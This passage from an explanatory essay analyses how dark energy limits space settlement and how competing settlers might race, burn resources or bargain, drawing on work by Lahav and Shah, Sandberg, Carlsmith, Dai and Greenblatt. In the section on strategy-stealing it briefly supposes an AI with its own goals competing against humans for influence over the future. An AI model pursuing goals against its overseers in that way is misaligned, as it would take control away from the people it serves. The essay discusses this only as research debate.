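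### Running the formula into the future

Dark energy's future behavior matters much more to settlers than its past behavior. Lahav and Shah extend the fitted formula to 70 billion years after the Big Bang, using rounded values of −0.75 for w₀ and −0.85 for wₐ. In the formula, w rises linearly with the scale factor, and with these values it passes −1/3 when the universe is about one and a half times its present size.

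On this path, the expansion stops speeding up about 5.4 billion years from now. Lahav and Shah describe matter as dominating again after about 6 billion years, but by their formula dark energy remains denser than matter for nearly 60 billion years, even though it no longer accelerates the expansion. Dark energy then fades so fast that matter alone eventually sets the expansion rate, and there is no longer a limit on how far light can reach.

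The extra reachable space would grow slowly. Light leaving today would take about 30 billion years to pass the farthest distance it could ever reach with a cosmological constant. Later, its distance, measured at today's scale, would grow with the cube root of time, so the number of galaxies within reach would grow in proportion to time. After ten trillion years, when only the smallest stars still burn, light could have reached about ten thousand times as many galaxies as a cosmological constant would ever allow.

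The data do not justify extending the formula this far. Astronomers chose it as a convenient summary of the past, and every observation comes from a time when the universe was no larger than it is now. The formula also makes w reach 0 in about 12 billion years, exceed 1 in about 33 billion and keep rising without limit, which is absurd because w can never exceed 1 for an ordinary field.

Very different futures are consistent with the same past. The next table uses Lahav and Shah's values for today's universe and changes only the future values of w.

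| What w does from now on | Light's reach, in billions of light-years | Volume, compared with a cosmological constant |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to −1 at once | 15.9 | The same |
| Stays at −0.75 | 25.6 | 4.2 times |
| Keeps rising as in the formula | No limit | No limit |

No measurement made so far can tell these three possibilities apart, because they differ only in the future. Even a 5σ discovery would show only that dark energy has changed. Cosmologists would need a theory of what dark energy is to predict how far future settlers could reach. If most of it faded but a small constant part remained, that part would eventually dominate and bring back the limit at a greater distance.

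Schilling also says that gravity might make the universe collapse in a Big Crunch. Room to expand would then be finite again, because time would run out. Lahav and Shah give two ways this could happen, though the data favour neither. The cosmological constant could be negative, or dark energy could fade in a universe whose space curves back on itself.

### A race without a limit

If the limit did disappear, a lone restarting settler would lose no galaxies by being slow, but would reach them later. Once matter controls the universe's expansion, a settler that travels 1% slower takes about 3% longer to reach a distant galaxy, so the delay is proportionally as large as the loss of territory it replaces.

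A coasting probe would still have a finite range for any w below 1/3, because it loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes even when the expansion is slowing down. By the fitted formula, a probe launched at 99% of light speed could travel at most about 170 billion light-years, measured at today's scale. Settlers could make use of unlimited room only if they stopped along the way to relaunch.

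Between neighbours, unlimited room would bring back the endless race that Hanson assumed in 1998. The faster side's share would eventually approach 100%, however small the difference in speed. If their homes were ten light-years apart and the slower side had Shulman's speed shortfall of a trillionth, then after ten trillion years it would still have 48.7% of the galaxies reached. Its share would fall to one eighth only after about 10¹⁷ years, long after the last stars have gone out. With a shortfall of a billionth, it would have about three millionths of the galaxies after ten trillion years, which is still more than half a billion galaxies.

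So Shulman's conclusion doesn't strictly need an event horizon. If the difference in speed is as small as he estimated, the slow growth of the reachable region protects the slower side for as long as stars shine. Dark energy changes the outcome only when the shortfall in speed is between roughly a trillionth and a billionth. For larger shortfalls, even a horizon wouldn't preserve the slower side's share.

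Without a limit on how far civilisations could expand, rarity would also no longer keep them apart. Any civilisation that kept expanding would eventually meet a rival, as long as others were scattered through space, however thinly.

### Clusters that stay together

Gravity keeps some settlers within reach of each other whether or not the horizon exists. Sandberg notes that even some superclusters, the largest groupings of galaxies, will hold together as the universe expands, though the bound parts are typically less than 20 million parsecs (65 million light-years) across. Unless w falls below −1, dark energy will not break up these small regions, so even settlers too slow to leave will keep access to them. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) calculates that, in the standard model, a coasting craft needs more than 1% of light speed to get beyond the Virgo cluster,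 the nearest large one.

Inside a bound region, a speed difference of 1% delays the slower settler by at most about 650,000 years. If the first settler to reach a galaxy keeps it, that delay is enough for a faster rival from the same home to take every galaxy in the region. A settler who wants only one cluster therefore gains nothing from the horizon while settlers are still competing to reach galaxies first.

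Once a cosmological constant has isolated the bound clusters from each other, the slower settler benefits because no attacker can reach its clusters from outside. It has to defend each one only against rivals within it. If dark energy faded, the clusters would never become isolated, and gravity would keep pulling them together into larger ones. The slower settler would then have to defend its territory for as long as it wanted to use it.

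## 2025–2026: Whether spending more still wins a larger share

Shulman argued that settlers who care about good lives can keep up with Locusts by expanding first and living well later. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether this works against settlers with locust-like values, who would burn a new galaxy for a 1% boost on the way to the next one rather than keep it. Settlers who want galaxies for anything else, even making paper clips, would hesitate to do the same.

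If burning a galaxy wins the Locusts a larger share of the next ones, others can match them only by destroying what they want to keep. Otherwise, the Locusts use up their own resources for no gain.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Carlsmith frames this as a possible failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he credits to Paul Christiano. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a case in which humans control 99% of the world's resources and AI with its own goals controls 1%. Jessica Taylor had argued that humans should then end up with 99% of the influence over the future. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much of it. This argument works only if humans can copy, or "steal", any strategy the AI could use and apply it to their own goals.

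In Carlsmith's version, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage. A utilitarian competing with a paper-clip maker can do everything the paper-clip maker does until the end, then build happy minds instead of paper clips. Shulman's plan for the Eudaimonians applies the same idea to space.

Utilitarians and paper-clip makers may still waste resources by racing each other, but both would prefer to waste less, so they have a reason to make a deal. Locusts have no such reason, because they want to burn resources. Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages of good values. Agents who hold them may refuse to lie or steal, have frail humans to protect, spend resources on keeping their values stable, or stop to think about whether a strategy is wrong.

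He admits that the Locusts are a slightly unfair example, since he could pick whichever values would be hardest to compete with. He also doubts that a future run by Locusts would be entirely worthless. They would need intelligence to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and consciousness might come with intelligence, though he is less hopeful about pleasure or kindness to the weak. He says that whether burning resources would really give them an advantage depends on the physics of space settlement, in which he is not an expert.

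### The price of speed

Wei Dai, who had questioned Hanson's paper in 1998, argued about this physics with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt thought that if people could reliably give AI their own goals, competition over the long-run future would mostly divide a fixed total. Dai replied that space settlement looks more like Hanson's race, in which settlers use up resources to win a larger share. Greenblatt answered that a very small fraction of resources would be enough to send "an absurd number of probes" at nearly maximal speed, so using more would not help. He added that he had not looked into the question seriously and might be completely wrong.

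Dai responded with a language model's passage that he said matched his understanding. According to the passage, each step closer to light speed takes so much more energy that settlers in an uncoordinated race would have to use almost everything they own for propulsion. Another participant objected that the passage wasn't nearly quantitative enough.

The missing numbers, shown in the table, come from Sandberg's formulas. Suppose settlers send one 30-gram replicator to each of 20 billion galaxies, and that they can turn matter entirely into energy, lose no energy in the launch, and brake with an ideal rocket that emits only light. The calculation ignores dust and the expansion of the universe.

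| Gamma | Delay behind light over 10 billion light-years | Matter used by the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 million years | 120 million tonnes, an asteroid about 450 metres wide |
| 1,000 | 5,000 years | 1.2 trillion tonnes, an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide |
| 1 million | 2 days | Slightly more than the dwarf planet Ceres |
| 100 million | 16 seconds | Twice the mass of the Earth |

The language model's claim that the resources needed rise steeply was correct, but they start from almost nothing. Once both sides travel at a gamma of one million, neither could arrive more than two days earlier by burning an entire galaxy. Carlsmith's Locusts would have no reason to burn a galaxy for a 1% boost if burning an asteroid gave them practically the same boost.

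Sandberg calculates that settlers must harvest a region only 464 times as wide for a gamma of 100 million as for a gamma of 2, but he leaves out the extra braking fuel. With that fuel included, an ideal rocket would require a region about 175,000 times as wide. This barely affects his conclusion, because the starting region is so small. To send a replicator to each of 10²² stars at a gamma of 100 million, settlers would have to burn about three million suns, or roughly one star in 80,000 in the Milky Way.

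Dust would probably stop probes at speeds well below 99.9% of light speed, but even a fleet large enough to get unshielded probes through at that speed would need only about three years of the Sun's energy output.

Dai conceded that extra speed eventually stops giving settlers a meaningful advantage. But he argued that they could probably still gain one by sending more colony ships, with warships to escort them.

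### A contest over one galaxy

Dai illustrated this with a simple game. Two players each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2 by burning some of what they own. If one player burns x and the other burns y, the first ends up with

(0.5 − x) + x/(x + y).

The first term is what the player keeps of Galaxy 1, and the second is its share of Galaxy 2. Burning a little more reduces the first term by the amount burned and raises the second at the rate y/(x + y)², so the player should keep burning until that rate falls to 1. Since both players face the same choice, x equals y, the rate is 1/(4x), and each burns 0.25. They split Galaxy 2 evenly and end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each, compared with one galaxy each if they had split it without burning anything.

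Dai's formula assumes that a player who burns twice as much as its rival has twice the rival's chance of winning. Economists who study such contests often add an exponent, r, for how strongly effort decides the outcome. The first player's share becomes

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ).

For a prize worth V, the same calculation gives

x = rV/4,

provided both players own at least that much. Together they burn rV/2, half the prize when r is 1 and all of it when r is 2. Above 2, a player would do better to give up than to match such a rival, so there is no stable level of effort for both.

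Locusts don't follow this rule, because they see no point in keeping anything. In Dai's game, a Locust would burn its entire half of Galaxy 1. The last two columns of the table show how an ordinary player fares against a Locust when the player chooses its best level of effort.

| r | Odds for a player who burns twice as much | Burned by each of two ordinary players | Final score of each | Ordinary player's share of Galaxy 2 against a Locust | Its final score |
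|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 29% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 to 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 32% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 to 1 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 43% | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 1.007 to 1 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 49% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |

Greenblatt and Dai can both be right about the resources a probe requires and still disagree about r. If r is close to zero, ordinary settlers burn very little and Locusts win barely more than half of the contested galaxy. If r is close to 1, settlers waste a lot even when there are no Locusts, and a Locust wins most of the contested galaxy.

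### What extra ships can win

Probes that take few resources to build and launch don't by themselves make r small. In Dai's formula only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so doubling a fleet doubles the odds whether it weighs a gram or as much as a star. Sandberg's figures imply that settlers who turned one solar system into probes and launch energy could send 54,000 tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. (His paper gives a tenth of this mass, which does not match its own figures for smaller regions.) A rival could respond by using two solar systems.

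In Sandberg's lottery at the speed limit, each side wins in proportion to the tickets it buys, which makes it Dai's game with r equal to 1. Sandberg still concludes that fast settlement need not waste significant resources, because he sees no reason for very large fleets except to replace probes lost on the way. How much the lottery wastes depends on how long extra tickets keep improving the odds.

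Extra spacecraft soon stop helping as insurance against accidents. Where dust gives a fleet of 40 a 27% chance of missing its target galaxy, a fleet of 400 would miss it only about twice in a million attempts, so enlarging the fleet further would barely reduce the risk.

A side that sends more probes can also land in more places. If one side lands ten probes across a galaxy while the other lands one, and each star goes to the nearest colony, the first side gets about ten elevenths of the stars on average. In this case r is 1, but only until each side has a probe for every star. With the same ideal rocket and a gamma of 10, 250 billion probes would use about 1.5 billion tonnes of matter, roughly the mass of an asteroid a kilometre wide. Both sides can easily supply that much, so neither gains a lasting advantage.

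From then on, a larger fleet wins more stars mainly by force. Dai's warships could matter a lot, because a defender who has just landed does not yet control the star's energy. Nobody knows how strongly numbers would affect the outcome of such a battle. r stays at 1 if the larger force wins in proportion to its size, but could be higher if a small advantage usually decides the whole fight.

How much is destroyed at a given r also depends on the length of the flights. Suppose two groups each own half of the Milky Way and can launch directly at all 20 billion reachable galaxies. With r equal to 1, the formula implies that each would burn five billion galaxies, but each has only half a galaxy. Even if both burned everything they had, they would destroy one galaxy in 20 billion. Their colonies could go on fighting over stars, but the race between galaxies would be over.

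Dai therefore asked whether direct flights across the universe are feasible. He suggested that settlers might only be able to compete for targets within about ten times the average distance between neighbouring galaxies. By Ord's count that is about 100 million light-years, so they would need some 165 hops to reach the edge. On the outer hops, each settled galaxy has roughly one new galaxy ahead of it, and settlers would play something like Dai's game on each one. They would burn about half of every galaxy they passed through if r were 1, or half a percent if r were 0.01. They would burn more if a galaxy were also the only base for reaching those beyond it, because winning it would then be worth more than one galaxy.

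But burning half a galaxy takes time, because settlers must first reach its stars, which lie up to 100,000 light-years apart. Suppose a rival builds its launchers in 40 years and leaves at 99.96% of light speed. Nothing that sets out 50,000 years later can overtake it within 100 million light-years. Settlers who rely on starlight could also burn little in those 40 years, since the Sun radiates only about three trillionths of its mass in that time.

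Dai answered that settlers might turn matter into energy much faster, for instance by feeding it to small black holes, which give off their mass as radiation. Each star's colony could then launch its own ships without waiting for the rest of the galaxy. Known physics seems to allow this kind of conversion, but it is much more speculative than a swarm of mirrors around a star.

Ord said he had once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race to settle the galaxy would waste most of its resources. After looking into it, he put the chance at around 30%. He pointed out that Hanson's papers never estimate how much is lost, and would be consistent with a loss of less than a millionth if settlers used only the starlight emitted during the race. He also thought settlers could probably reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, leaving too few generations for them to become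 Locusts, though he was less sure about settlement between galaxies. He saw no strong arguments either way yet.

The physics favours Greenblatt on speed if settlers can reach a practical speed limit with a small part of their resources. It favours him on numbers if they can fly directly to distant galaxies, or if they must leave each galaxy before they can use up much of it. Dai's scenario requires short hops, a quick way of turning stars into energy, and battles in which larger fleets keep winning more territory. Nothing in known physics rules out that combination, so Dai's objection narrows Greenblatt's claim without refuting it.

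### Bargains and threats

Greenblatt also expected settlers to negotiate, because he thought few of them would have strongly locust-like values. In Dai's game with r equal to 1, each player gains a quarter of a galaxy if they agree to split Galaxy 2 without burning anything. But if one player sends nothing, the other can win the entire galaxy under the formula by secretly sending a single ship.

Allowing small fleets doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. If each player may burn 0.01 and both comply, each ends up with 0.99. A player who secretly burns 0.09 instead wins nine tenths of Galaxy 2 and ends up with 1.31. Agreements therefore need inspections, which are much easier before the groups leave their home system than after they have spread across a galaxy.

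Better technology could make agreements easier to trust. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detection, if possible, might help people coordinate, and that AI systems with stable goals could enforce rules over long periods. He also notes that the coordination problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet.

Someone in Carlsmith's audience raised the same difficulty. A civilisation that suppresses competition at home to protect good values may later lose to aliens who let competition continue. Carlsmith accepted this, but guessed that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach. He still thought the best futures would require people to keep locust-like values from gaining power, even though the control needed to do so could become oppressive.

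Dai's main reply to Greenblatt was that easy negotiation doesn't make strategy-stealing work, because some parties can make threats that others can't copy. He gave another small game in which only one side can win. A and B each value their own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0, but A values B's victory at 2 and B values A's at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both. If A passes, B gets the same choices, with the 60% chance going to B. If B also passes, each has a 50% chance of winning.

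On its turn, B would press the button, because a 60% chance of winning is worth 1.8 to it and an even chance is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this. Surrendering is worth 2 to A, compared with 1.8 for pressing and 1.2 for passing, so A surrenders. The side that cares more about the other's success therefore loses, even though neither side takes a risk or burns anything.

A gives up only because it values B's victory at more than 1.8. Eudaimonians would value a Locust victory at close to zero, so they would press the button and accept a 40% chance of ruin. This sort of threat works best for rivals whose victory the Eudaimonians would find fairly good.

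Dai also argued that the total may depend on how settlers divide it, because of black-hole negentropy. A computer that erases information has to get rid of entropy, and a black hole colder than its surroundings can absorb it. The amount it can absorb grows with the square of its mass, so half the matter provides only a quarter of the capacity. If this capacity is what settlers value, an even split gives each side a quarter of the whole's value. A fair coin toss for everything gives each side half on average, so both would prefer it to the split.

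Settlers could avoid the gamble by building one black hole together and sharing its use. The argument also applies only to matter they can gather in one place. A settler with two clusters that dark energy has isolated from each other would have two black holes, with only twice the capacity of one.

Conflict could still waste a great deal even if launches burn almost nothing. Sandberg thinks most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the far future, when the universe is colder. Settlers who expected an attack might use them too early, which he thinks could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. An agreement to limit the size of fleets would prevent this loss only if it also made each side confident that its territory would stay safe for trillions of years.
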